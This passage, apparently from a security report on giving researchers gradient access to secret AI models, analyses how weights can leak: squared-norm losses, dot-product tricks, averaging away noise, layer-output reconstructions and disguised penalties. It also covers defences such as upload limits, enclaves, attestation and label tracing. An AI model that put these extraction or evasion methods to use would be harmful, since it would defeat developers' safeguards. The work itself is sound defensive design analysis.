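The user can also recover the sign with the loss ½(θᵢ + 10)², whose gradient has norm |θᵢ + 10|. For the second weight in the example, the norm is 8.8, and subtracting 10 gives −1.2. One request is enough as long as no weight is below −10. If the service reports a separate norm for each of 500 matrices, the user can read one weight from every matrix at once.

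Dot products between gradients leak weights in the same way. The loss θᵢ has a gradient of 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, so the dot product of that gradient with the squared-norm gradient is θᵢ, including its sign.

Summaries therefore need the output-only rule as well. It excludes all of these losses, though a norm can still disclose something about the weights. In the two-weight model y = abx, with a = 2 and b = 3, the output for x = 1 is 6 and its weight gradient is (3, 2), with norm √13. A user who sees both numbers knows that ab = 6 and a² + b² = 13, so

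(a + b)² = 13 + 12 = 25
(a − b)² = 13 − 12 = 1

The weights must be 2 and 3, although the user can't tell which is which or whether both are negative. In a large model, each norm gives one equation in billions of unknowns.

Dot products of output-only gradients hide individual weights better. For a linear layer and two one-token prompts, the dot product is

(δ₁ · δ₂)(h₁ · h₂)

where δ is the error signal and h the layer's input for each prompt. It depends only on how similar the two prompts' signals and inputs are. Even a complete table of dot products for many examples determines their gradients only up to a rotation, because rotating every gradient together leaves the table unchanged.

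This protection disappears if users can supply one of the two vectors. The dot product of a gradient with (1, 0, 0, …) is the gradient's first entry, and the user can read the other entries the same way. A single request covering 10,000 examples also returns a table of about 50 million different dot products, so the service needs to limit the number of values it returns as well as the number of requests.

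### The counting bound

The limit on total data discussed earlier also sets a minimum number of answers. Seventy billion 16-bit weights hold 1.12 trillion bits, so if each answer is one 32-bit number, a full uncompressed copy needs at least

1.12 trillion / 32 = 35 billion answers

There are at most 2³²ⁿ possible series of n answers. If n is below 35 billion, there are more possible models than series, so some different models must give identical answers. This is true for any loss, including one built from the weights, and even if the user chooses each request based on earlier answers. But the service has to count everything the user can observe, including loss values, error messages and response times.

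If a service allows a million 32-bit answers a day, or 4 MB, a full copy of the weights would take at least 96 years. A thief who wants less than a full copy needs fewer answers.

| What the thief wants | Answers needed, at least | Time at a million a day |
|---|---|---|
| All 70 billion weights at 16 bits | 35 billion | 96 years |
| All weights at 1.15 bits each | 2.5 billion | 7 years |
| All weights at 0.1 bits each | 219 million | 7 months |
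| A rank-16 adapter for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 65,536 | Under two hours |

The last row matters to a company that has fine-tuned an open model, since the secret may be only the adapters.

The compressed sizes come from Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They compressed a 1.5-billion-weight model, Qwen2-1.5B, to 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 56.5 to 54.9. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, was retrained on much less data and fell further, from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per weight. The figure of 0.1 bits is more speculative, because they did not run full evaluations of Llama-3-70B at that size. They found that its compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals.

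A user of a gradient interface would also find it harder to compress the model than the attacker Brown and colleagues assume, who already controls the server and can run the compression there. A user whose loss can refer to the weights might build the compression into the formula, but one whose loss can refer only to the outputs has no direct way to do so.

The counting bound applies to copying the weights and does not limit how much a few bits can help a weaker model. In an experiment in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a small model asked a larger one ten yes/no questions about its own attempt at a problem. This recovered 23 to 72 per cent of the performance gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. But much of the gain came from the small model rechecking its work. On school mathematics problems, it recovered 23 per cent of the gap with the larger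 model's answers and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions.

### Output limits for whole data centres

Security researchers have proposed the same kind of limit for ordinary AI services. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) made a detailed early case for capping the total data that leaves a company's servers. The author gave a 25 per cent chance that this could fairly cheaply prevent any theft of the weights that didn't involve breaching physical security, and a 60 per cent chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* (May 2025) reports that the company had introduced preliminary controls of this kind, which can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

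A chat service can't easily set a tight limit on outgoing data because its legitimate traffic is so large. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) estimates that a data centre sends out 1 to 10 TB of generated text a day, roughly the size of a leading model's weights. A gradient interface that serves a few research groups with a million numbers a day would send less than a 200,000th of that, so its developer could set a much tighter limit.

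Another defence is to check ordinary-looking text for hidden weights. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) rerun a sample of a model's responses on a trusted server with the same random seed and flag words that the model would have been unlikely to produce. On a 30-billion-weight model, an attacker who avoided detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the output's capacity, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200.

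Rinberg and colleagues' method, which checks outputs by rerunning the computation, would not catch a squared-norm request. A gradient service that returns θ has done what the user asked, so a rerun would produce the same answer. Rinberg and colleagues note that their method offers no defence when a model reveals its weights as intended behaviour.

### Clipping and noise

A service that returns full-length gradients can clip them to a maximum norm of C, then add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry.

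Suppose a user can submit the squared-norm loss and all P weights have the same size, differing only in sign. After clipping, each entry has size C/√P, so the signal-to-noise ratio in one answer is

(C/√P) / (σC) = 1/(σ√P)

If the service draws fresh noise for each call, averaging N answers divides the noise by √N. The ratio reaches 1 when

N = σ²P

Reading the weights one at a time takes as many calls. The user scales the loss ½θᵢ² so that its gradient just reaches C, which puts the whole signal into one entry. (If the gradient exceeded C, clipping would hide the weight's size and leave only its sign.) The signal-to-noise ratio is now 1/σ, so each weight takes σ² calls and all P weights take σ²P.

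With three weights, C = 1 and σ = 2, both methods take 12 calls to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. Reading the weights together gives a signal of 1/√3, or about 0.58, per weight, and averaging 12 answers reduces the noise from 2 to about 0.58. Reading them separately gives a signal of 1 per weight, and averaging four answers per weight reduces the noise from 2 to 1.

With σ = 1, reading all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model takes 70 billion calls, but reading only k chosen weights takes σ²k calls. Reading a thousand weights therefore takes a thousand calls, or 100,000 for a signal ten times the noise. A thousand weights could be enough, for example, to find out which open model a company started from.

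A ratio of 1 gives a poor copy, since the typical error is as large as the weight itself. Information theory gives a limit that doesn't depend on the method. An entry with signal s and noise σC conveys at most ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²C²) bits on average, where s² is the signal's average square. Clipping keeps the sum of all the squared signals at or below C². Since ln(1 + x) is never more than x, the entries together convey at most

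1/(2σ² ln 2) ≈ 0.72/σ² bits

With σ = 1, a 140 GB answer therefore discloses less than one bit about the weights, and recovering 1.12 trillion bits takes at least 1.55 trillion calls. This limit holds even if the loss refers directly to the weights, as long as the service returns nothing else.

The noise also hinders legitimate users. With σ = 1, the length of the noise vector is about √P times C, or 265,000 times the longest gradient the service allows. A researcher who needs every entry of the gradient has to make as many calls as a thief. A researcher who needs only the gradient's component along one known direction can make fewer, because the noise in that direction is only σC.

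### Averaging away the noise

The calculation assumes that users can repeat a request and get fresh noise each time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, tested repeated queries on their system, which adds noise to a model's output scores, not its gradients. They proved that repeating a query M times reduces the noise variance by at most a factor of M.

They protected an image classifier with enough noise to leave it 75 per cent of its normal accuracy, then trained copies on its answers.

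| Answers averaged per image | Copy's accuracy, fresh noise | Copy's accuracy, noise fixed by the input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | – |
| 4 | 56.9% | – |
| 16 | 60.4% | 50.3% |

Without any noise, the copy reached 60.5 per cent, so averaging 16 repeats removed almost all of the protection. If the system generates the noise from a seed fixed by the input, every repeat is identical and averaging doesn't help. But an attacker can get new noise by altering the input slightly. The paper calls the system "a cost-amplification mechanism, not a denial one".

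Fixed noise is harder to use safely in a gradient interface. If the seed depends only on the data, the user can submit the same data with two different weight penalties and subtract one returned gradient from the other. If neither gradient is large enough to be clipped, the noise cancels exactly and leaves a multiple of θ. If the seed depends on the whole request, the user can multiply the loss by 1.001 to get new noise. Either way, the service also needs to limit the number of requests.

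A limit on queries can make it harder to average out noise. *CREDIT* (2026) fixed the total number of queries and found that an attacker who repeated each one could use too few different inputs, and the copy's accuracy collapsed. The limit works there because copying a model from its predictions requires many different inputs, but a user with the squared-norm loss needs only to repeat one request, because that loss's gradient covers every weight.

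*Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about independent noise. With this noise, an attacker trying to copy a linear model needs more answers, roughly 1/ε for an expected squared error of ε, but can still reach any accuracy. The paper finds that effective noise has to depend on the queries and on the attack the defender expects.

Measurements on other systems also suggest that moderate noise slows copying without stopping it. *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance* (2025) added noise to the explanations that accompany a model's predictions. With up to 1,000 queries, the stolen copy agreed with the original on 60 to 78 per cent of cases at the lowest noise level and 50 to 72 per cent at the highest. *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence* (2026) added noise during training and found that more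 noise lowered the copy's accuracy, but that accuracy depended mainly on the number of queries.

The number of queries alone is not a reliable measure of risk. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) raised the number of queries from 100 to 10,000 in four attacks that train a copy of a language model on the model's answers. The copy's capability held steady in one attack, improved slightly in another and fell in the other two, depending on how each attack chose its queries and trained on the answers. These experiments did not test noisy weight gradients, and no published measurements of those are known.

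### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Two well-known methods protect gradients in federated learning, but both protect the people who contribute data. Secure aggregation lets a server add up participants' updates without seeing any of them individually. In a simple version, two participants with updates of 3 and 5 agree on a secret number, say 100. One sends 3 + 100 = 103 and the other sends 5 − 100 = −95. The server adds these to get 8, the correct total.

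The participants can see the model in this arrangement. In *CQSA* (2026), the server sends them the current weights at the start of each round. *EIFL* (Liao, Li and Wang, 2026) adds a layer of encryption to hide the new model from the server, but the participants still receive it. In a gradient interface, secure aggregation would hide each user's contribution to a sum but leave any weight penalty in the total.

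Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a result. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) gives the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and y that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

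Small values of ε and δ mean that the result is almost equally likely with or without any one record. The definition compares datasets and does not limit what the result reveals about the model. A service that ignored the user's data and returned θ, as the squared-norm gradient does, would give the same answer for x and y, so it would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0, the strongest privacy possible.

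The best-known training method of this kind, DP-SGD, was designed to make a model safer to release, not to keep it secret. It clips each example's gradient to norm C, adds the clipped gradients together and then adds noise of standard deviation σC. The noise is large enough to hide one example, but a weight penalty appears in all of them. If the user makes the penalty large enough to dominate every example's gradient, a batch of B examples gives B times the signal with the same noise, and the number of calls falls from σ²P to

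σ²P/B²

For 70 billion weights and σ = 1, a batch of 1,000 examples reduces the number of calls needed from 70 billion to 70,000. A batch of about 265,000 examples needs only one call. To protect the model, a service has to clip the total for the whole batch instead of each example.

The service could also adapt the definition of differential privacy to compare two models instead of two datasets. If it clips every answer to norm C, the answers from any two models differ by at most 2C before it adds noise, so a large enough σ makes them hard to tell apart. Each further call weakens the guarantee, so it holds only while the service limits each person's total calls across all the accounts they control.

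## Enforcing the limits inside a secure enclave

A limit on losses, gradients or calls protects the weights only if the service applies it to every request. A developer that runs the service on its own servers can enforce the limit without special hardware. Secure enclaves matter when the developer has to put the weights on a computer that someone else controls, or when the researcher wants to hide prompts and methods from the developer.

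### What an enclave and its attestation guarantee

A cloud company's customers normally take it on trust that the company does not look at their data and that it runs the program they asked for (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). An enclave addresses both concerns with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into the chip.

The chip creates a new encryption key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. An engineer who inspects the memory from outside sees only encrypted data.

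To show which program is running, the chip measures the software by taking a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes. The chip then signs this measurement with a private key, producing a signed report called an attestation. The manufacturer publishes certificates for its chips, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

A fingerprint means little to a user who doesn't know what software produced it. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore want developers to publish the source code in a form that always compiles to the same file, so that anyone can compile it and compare fingerprints. The user also sends a random number that the report must contain, which prevents someone from passing off an old report as new. These guarantees fail if the chip's secrets leak, or if the manufacturer and the cloud company work together against the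 user.

Attestation shows which program is running, but the program can still be unsafe. Suppose an enclave runs a program that accepts any loss and returns its weight gradient. A user who submits the squared-norm loss for the three-weight model gets back (0.3, −1.2, 2.0) and now has the model, even though the memory stayed encrypted and the attestation was accurate.

### Putting the rules in the measured code

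The rules about losses and outputs therefore have to be in the software that the chip measures. Otherwise, someone could change them undetected. WhatsApp had a similar flaw in its AI features, which process some private messages in enclaves so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the system loaded configuration files after taking the fingerprint. A malicious employee could have added a setting that made the enclave load other code, such as a program that copied every message to a secret server, and the attestation would still have been valid.

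A gradient service that kept its list of permitted losses in such a file would have the same weakness. Whoever controlled the machine could add the squared-norm loss to the list without changing the fingerprint. The same applies to settings for the noise level, the size of answers and the kind of gradient the service returns.

Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the attestation report contained no random number from the user, so an attacker who broke into an enclave once could reuse it indefinitely. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 problems, partly fixed four, and deliberately left the other eight, all minor, unfixed.

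A model developer could also encrypt the weights and release the key only to an enclave whose fingerprint matches that of the approved gradient service. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a similar arrangement for voice transcripts, in which a key store inside an enclave controls which programs can decrypt them.

Output budgets need extra care because they must carry over between sessions. If the enclave keeps the count of answers only in its own memory, anyone who can restart it can reset the count to zero. The developer could instead keep the count on its own servers and withhold the key once a user reaches the limit.

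All of this code needs expert review. The security firm NCC Group (2025) used ten consultants and 100 person-days to review Google's Private AI Compute, another enclave-based service. A gradient service might be much smaller, but it would rely on similar attestation and encryption.

### A job in PySyft

PySyft, an open-source tool from the non-profit OpenMined, is the best-documented system for running one organisation's code on another's secret model. A typical job has six steps.

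| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mock assets | Each side provides a fake version of its secret model or data, in the same format as the real one |
| Submission | The researcher writes code using the mock versions and submits it with rules for its use |
| Review | Both sides read the code and check the enclave's attestation |
| Signing | Both sides approve and sign the code |
| Execution | The real model and data travel to the enclave over encrypted connections, and the enclave runs the code |
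| Release | The agreed recipients get the result, and the enclave shuts down |

The developer could help screen gradient requests by running each submitted loss on a mock model with invented weights and checking whether the output contained them. This would expose a plain squared-norm loss, but the code could include a condition that returned harmless output on the mock model and the weights on the real one.

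OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes one standard rule that ties a job's code to a named asset and another that allows the code to run only once. Neither protects the weights here, because the squared-norm loss needs only one run on the approved model. PySyft has no built-in rule that releases only aggregated results, but users can write their own rules. For example, a custom rule could reject any result longer than 1,000 numbers.

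### The pilots so far

OpenMined tested the process in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the small trial. It used GPT-2, an old open model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on an NVIDIA H100, a chip for AI calculations.

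With everyone on a call, the job took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Agreeing on and approving it took 26 minutes and 52 seconds, and transferring the assets, running the model and returning the results took the other 1 minute and 11 seconds. At that rate, a researcher who wanted to try 20 losses in a day would need about nine hours of approvals, although one approval could cover several losses submitted together.

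The first trial with a secret model came in August 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced that outside organisations had tested one of Google's Gemini models without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and adds that Google could not see the responses either.

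The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran tests using unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran tests using its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

*Double Blind Evals* is the technical paper on these tests. In the design it describes, the evaluator receives aggregate scores, but in the AVERI test the institute's staff assessed the model's outputs themselves. The paper is also frank about three gaps:

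- Google's model relied on proprietary code that AVERI could neither inspect in full nor check automatically. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not reproduce the exact builds of the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Because of these gaps, AVERI had to trust Google with its prompts. The gaps posed less of a risk to Google's weights, which were more exposed through the code the evaluator submitted and the results that left the enclave.

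None of the trials returned gradients. The 2024 pilot only ran the model on its inputs, and the Gemini evaluations collected responses to prompts. The organisations therefore never had to agree on a rule for custom losses or a limit on how many numbers a gradient request could return.

### Why human review is hard

Someone who knows about the squared-norm loss can easily spot it in a short piece of code, but it is harder to notice in a long training program, where weight penalties are routine.

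*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed how easily a malicious penalty can pass for an ordinary one. In the paper's scenario, a company trains a model on private data using someone else's code. The code runs in isolation and cannot contact its author, but it hides some of the data in the model's weights. When the company publishes the model, the code's author extracts the data from the weights.

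One method stores a secret bit in the sign of each weight, with positive for 1 and negative for 0. For a list s of desired signs, each +1 or −1, it adds this penalty to the loss:

P = (λ/n) × [max(0, −θ₁s₁) + max(0, −θ₂s₂) + … + max(0, −θₙsₙ)]

Only weights with the wrong sign add to the penalty, each in proportion to its absolute value. Suppose the three-weight model, θ = (0.3, −1.2, 2.0), has to store the signs (+, +, −). Only the first weight has the right sign, so the penalty is (λ/3)(0 + 1.2 + 2.0). Training reduces the penalty by pushing the second weight up and the third down until they change sign.

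Many developers use an ordinary penalty that adds up the sizes of all the weights, which here would be 0.3 + 1.2 + 2.0. If every weight has the wrong sign, the two penalties differ only by a constant factor. A reviewer would have to notice the list s and ask where it came from.

Song and colleagues tried several methods of hiding data. One wrote the data directly into the weights of a text classifier, which then leaked 70 per cent of its 10,000 training documents without losing accuracy.

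Song and colleagues used the weights to smuggle out training data, whereas a malicious user of a gradient interface already has the data and wants the weights. Isolating the code prevents neither leak, because the result that the owner agreed to release contains the secret. The user of a gradient interface also has less to disguise, because the squared-norm penalty is a standard one, while Song's only looked like one. To block it, a reviewer would have to reject a term that is harmless in almost any other setting.

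Routine software tests are unlikely to help. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, examined three popular machine-learning codebases and found that the tests checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. The squared-norm loss is a single number, as a loss should be, so it would pass. They described manual review as the only defence then available against malicious code in open-source machine-learning tools. They thought careful inspection could find their own attack, which changed the loss calculation to plant a backdoor in the trained model.

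PySyft has also relied heavily on reviewers. According to GitLab's security advisory *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), versions up to 0.9.5 did not check submitted code for dangerous operations and ran approved code without proper isolation. If a reviewer approved malicious code by mistake, an attacker could take control of the whole server. The advisory rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The Gemini evaluation with AVERI used a later version, from the 0.10 series.

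### Restricting the operations

A service can instead check automatically that submitted code uses only permitted operations. Trask, Messing and colleagues use this method for code that one side wants to keep secret. A researcher can hide part of a program, and a tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden part calls only functions on an agreed list. The list excludes functions that could send data over a network.

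Restricting the loss function to a list of approved operations prevents hidden code from contacting the outside world, but the code can still put secrets in its official result. The squared-norm loss needs only multiplication and addition, which any useful list must include.

A stricter list would also exclude any operation that reads the weights. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NDIF, the shared research service for open models, blocks direct access to the model's parameters and allows only listed operations, so that users cannot interfere with one another's experiments. The rule is not meant to keep the weights secret, since the models are open. The project's website lists access to parameters among the features of NNsight, the tool researchers use to write their experiments.

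Blocking direct access is not enough to keep weights secret if users can apply the model's layers to inputs of their own. Take the linear layer from earlier, with the weights

W =
(2, −1, 0.5)
(1, 3, −2)

Applying this layer to (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) gives its three columns. Half the sum of the squares of all six outputs is

½(4 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 0.25 + 4) = 9.625

This is the squared-norm loss for W, and its weight gradient is W. The user built it without an operation that reads a weight.

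Researchers have good reasons to apply layers out of order. The PyPI download page for *nnsight* includes an example that passes a middle layer's activations straight to the model's final layers to see which word the model would predict at that point. A service that allowed this would have to make sure the input came from the model and not the user.

### Tracing how the weights reach the loss

Another approach is to follow the weights through the calculation. This works best if the user submits a list of operations and their connections instead of a program. NNsight's original design turned an experiment into an intervention graph, in which each node is a value or an operation and each arrow shows where a value goes next. The server receives the graph as data, so it can examine the experiment before running anything.

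Anthropic's internal research tool Garçon, by contrast, lets researchers run arbitrary code on a model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that this makes it unsafe for users to share a copy of the model, so each needs their own. Arbitrary code would also make automatic checks harder, because a program's actions may not be determined until it runs.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes a suitable method, developed for a different problem. AI services often process several users' requests together, and a tampered model could put one user's data into another's answer. The proposed defence labels each user's input and tracks the labels through the model's graph, with every result inheriting the labels of everything that went into it. If an answer carries only its own user's label, no other user's data has entered it. Because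 these graphs have few branches, the method can prove that users' data stays separate, whereas analysis of ordinary programs can usually only flag possible leaks.

Two labels would be enough for a gradient interface, one for the model's weights and one for its official outputs. The outputs depend on the weights, but they get their own label because the developer has decided to let users build losses from them. The service then rejects any loss that carries the weight label. For example, it would reject a loss that combines the log-probability of a target token with a squared-norm penalty on the weights, because the penalty carries that label.

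| Value | Calculated from | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ | A normal run of the model | Output |
| a = −ℓ | ℓ | Output |
| s = ‖θ‖² | θ | Weight |
| L = a + 0.005s | a and s | Output and weight |

The service rejects *L* but would accept *a* on its own. It would also reject the loss built from layer outputs, because applying a layer to the user's own input produces a value with the weight label.

The check has to follow values as well as derivatives. Suppose the first weight is 0.3, and the user multiplies ℓ by a copy of it marked as constant, so that L = 0.3ℓ. A check on derivatives alone would approve this loss because the only derivatives from the weights to the loss pass through the output ℓ. But a user who knows that ℓ is −2 and L is −0.6 can divide to get the weight. If the service returns only gradients, the user can still recover the weight by comparing the gradient of L with the gradient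 of ℓ, since the first is 0.3 times the second. Labels catch this because the copy keeps the weight label.

Conditions also need labels. A loss that equals ℓ when the first weight is positive and 2ℓ when it is negative discloses that weight's sign, even though the weight appears in neither formula.

NNsight's graphs can also write values back into the model while it runs. If a user copied weights into a middle layer, the copied values could affect the final output in a way the developer never intended. The service would have to track labels through these edits and apply the weight label to the resulting output.

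The three checks give different results for the losses discussed here.

| Submitted loss | Human review | List of permitted operations | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of the weights | Easy to spot in short code | Passes if users can read weights | Fails |
| Squared norm built from layer outputs | Harder to spot | Passes if users can apply layers to their own inputs | Fails |
| Output multiplied by a constant copy of a weight | Harder to spot | Passes if users can read weights | Fails if the check follows values |
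| Ordinary prediction error | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Tracing sometimes rejects harmless losses. For example, adding θ₁ − θ₁ to a loss changes nothing, but the result still carries the weight label. Having to rewrite a harmless loss is a smaller problem than accepting a harmful one, which could disclose the developer's model to the researcher.

Tracing can also keep the researcher's method private. The enclave could run the check and report to the developer only whether the loss passed, much as syft-restrict does for blacked-out code. The developer would not need to read the loss, and the researcher could verify through attestation that nobody else had read it. Tinker needs no check because the user's loss runs on the user's own machine. A service could do something similar inside an enclave by running the loss in a separate compartment that receives the model's outputs but has no access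 to the weights.

No known published system applies label tracing to custom losses on a secret model. Even a perfect check would enforce only the output-only rule, and weight gradients of output-only losses can still reveal weights. The developer's measured software should therefore select which gradient to compute, shorten or add noise to the answer, and count requests, and the researcher's code should have no way to bypass these steps.

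Tracing also misses information that escapes through timing. If a calculation takes longer for some weights than for others, a user can learn something from the delay without receiving any forbidden value. *Architectural Backdoors* explicitly excludes such leaks from its method. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that they could become a larger problem when a model runs across many chips, since the timing of messages between chips may reveal details of the system. A service could reduce the risk by returning every answer after the same delay.

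## Which research each design permits and prevents

Every limit on a gradient interface rules out some research. How much that matters depends on which losses and gradients researchers need, and the best evidence about those needs is more than three years old.

### What researchers have needed

In April 2023 Bucknall and Trager collected 66 AI safety papers to see what kinds of model access researchers had used. They took 30 papers that five AI organisations had published since 2020, then added 36 that cited them. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

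| Research area | Papers | Papers that used only an API | Access the area needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 19 | 0 | Fine-tuning |
| Interpretability | 25 | 0 | Reading and changing weights and activations |
| Evaluation | 15 | 5 | Mostly queries, sometimes fine-tuning |
| Robustness | 7 | 1 | Fine-tuning and weight gradients |

Fine-tuning in this table includes training on a custom loss. The finding on gradients is weak because it rests on the seven robustness papers. Interpretability researchers were more interested in activations than in gradients, and one interviewee said "all the techniques" were based on activations.

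The sample also over-represents researchers who already had access. Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers, and 26 of those studied only models that their own organisations had built. The sample omits projects that outsiders gave up for lack of access. Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said they often chose projects based on the access they had.

The survey closed before the gradient-based attacks on Claude 2 and GPT-4 that Casper and colleagues cite. A new count would probably show more use of gradients in robustness research, but nobody appears to have published one.

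Later work describes how little access closed models allow. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) notes that the EU's AI Act sets no minimum conditions for outside research access and that British and American proposals were not binding. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) found no closed model that exposes its internal states, and none since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that gives the probability of any token a researcher chooses. A custom output-only loss needs those probabilities, so even the most restrictive design considered here would give researchers something new.

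### Six methods and the gradients they use

| Method | Loss or measure | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Compares the log-probabilities of two responses | Weight gradient |
| Gradient-guided prompt search | Minus the log-probability of a target response | Input gradient |
| Attribution to activations | Difference between two answers' log-probabilities | Gradient with respect to activations |
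| Influence functions | Prediction error on a query and on a training example | Weight gradient of each |
| Training with a penalty on weight change | Prediction error plus the penalty | Weight gradient |
| Fisher-information analysis | Log-probability of text the model generates | Weight gradient of each text separately |

**Preference training** includes direct preference optimisation, mentioned earlier, whose loss is

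L = −ln σ(β[(ℓ₁ − r₁) − (ℓ₂ − r₂)])

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the model's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, and r₁ and r₂ are those of a frozen reference model. The sigmoid function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting, often about 0.1. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred response has risen from −22 to −20 and that of the rejected one has fallen from −24 to −25. The expression in square brackets is then 3, and with β = 0.1 the loss is −ln σ(0.3), or about 0.55.

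The derivatives of the loss with respect to ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are about −0.043 and +0.043. The server needs only these two numbers to train the model, so the method fits an output-only rule. Thinking Machines also suggests using its custom losses for the Bradley–Terry loss, an older formula for learning from pairs of responses.

**Gradient-guided prompt search** uses input gradients to find a prompt that makes the model give a response it should withhold. Casper's group add that auditors can start one kind of search from the results of another, and that they tend to find more weaknesses this way than with a single method.

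*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists two other uses of gradients. Evaluators can look for phrases that trigger a hidden backdoor, or measure which parts of an input most affect a decision, for example to check whether a model relies on someone's race or sex. Input gradients can work for both.

**Attribution to activations** asks which parts of a model produce an answer. Researchers can run the model on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copy one activation from the first run into the second, and see how much the answer changes. This takes a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass:

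effect ≈ (activation in run 1 − activation in run 2) × slope

The slope is the derivative of the measure with respect to that activation in the second run. If an activation is 5 for France and 2 for Italy, and the slope of "Paris" minus "Rome" is 0.4, copying the France value into the Italy run should raise the difference by about 1.2. Tlaie and Farrell recommend the method for evaluations that researchers need to adjust and repeat, because it takes less computation than copying activations one at a time. They also cite the use of a related technique, causal mediation analysis, to detect gender bias in smaller language models.

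**Penalties on weight change** help a model learn or forget one thing without damaging the rest. Researchers use them in continual learning, where a model learns new tasks one after another, and in unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge such as how to make a weapon. If θ* is the list of weights before training, a common penalty is

(λ/2)[F₁(θ₁ − θ₁*)² + F₂(θ₂ − θ₂*)² + … + Fₙ(θₙ − θₙ*)²]

Each F measures how important a weight is to what the model has already learned. An output-only rule forbids this penalty because the penalty refers to the weights, but its gradient reveals less about them than the gradient of the squared-norm loss does. Suppose training has moved the three-weight model from (0.3, −1.2, 2.0) to (0.4, −1.2, 1.9), with F = (1, 5, 2) and λ = 0.1. The penalty's gradient is then (0.01, 0, −0.02). It depends on the change in the weights, so it is zero before training starts.

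The danger comes from letting the user choose θ*. If θ* is all zeros and every F is 1, the penalty is the squared-norm loss multiplied by λ. A developer could instead offer the penalty as a named loss, always measured from the model's starting weights, and keep the gradient on the server.

A penalty on changes in the model's answers can only partly replace a penalty on changes in its weights. In the two-weight model y = abx, moving (a, b) from (2, 3) to (1, 6) leaves every answer unchanged, so the answer penalty is zero, while a weight penalty of half the summed squared changes is ½(1 + 9) = 5. A researcher who wants to compare the two penalties therefore needs a design that permits both.

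**Fisher-information analysis** measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. Researchers often use it to calculate the F values in the penalty above. They generate texts from the model, calculate the gradient of each text's log-probability, square every entry and average the squares. They need each text's gradient separately because positive and negative entries can cancel if the gradients are averaged first. For example, if two texts give (3, 2) and (−3, 2), the squares average to (9, 4), but the average gradient is (0, 2), and squaring it would wrongly give the first weight a sensitivity of zero.

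### The methods under each design

In this table, "server runs it" means that the method is possible if the developer implements all of it and returns only the result.

| Method | Output-only loss, gradients kept on server | Output-only loss, weight gradients returned | Input gradients only | Aggregated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Possible: server applies the updates | Server runs it: user has no model to update | Impossible: needs weight gradients | Server runs it: returns test scores |
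| Prompt search | Server runs it: returns prompts | Server runs it: user lacks the embeddings to rank words | Possible: server may need to rank words | Server runs it: returns a shortlist |
| Attribution to activations | Server runs it: returns scores | Server runs it: user lacks separate activations and slopes | Impossible, unless users can reach inner layers | Server runs it: returns scores |
| Influence functions | Simple version possible: user trains on one example at a time | Possible: user multiplies the gradients | Impossible: needs weight gradients | Server runs it: returns one number per pair |
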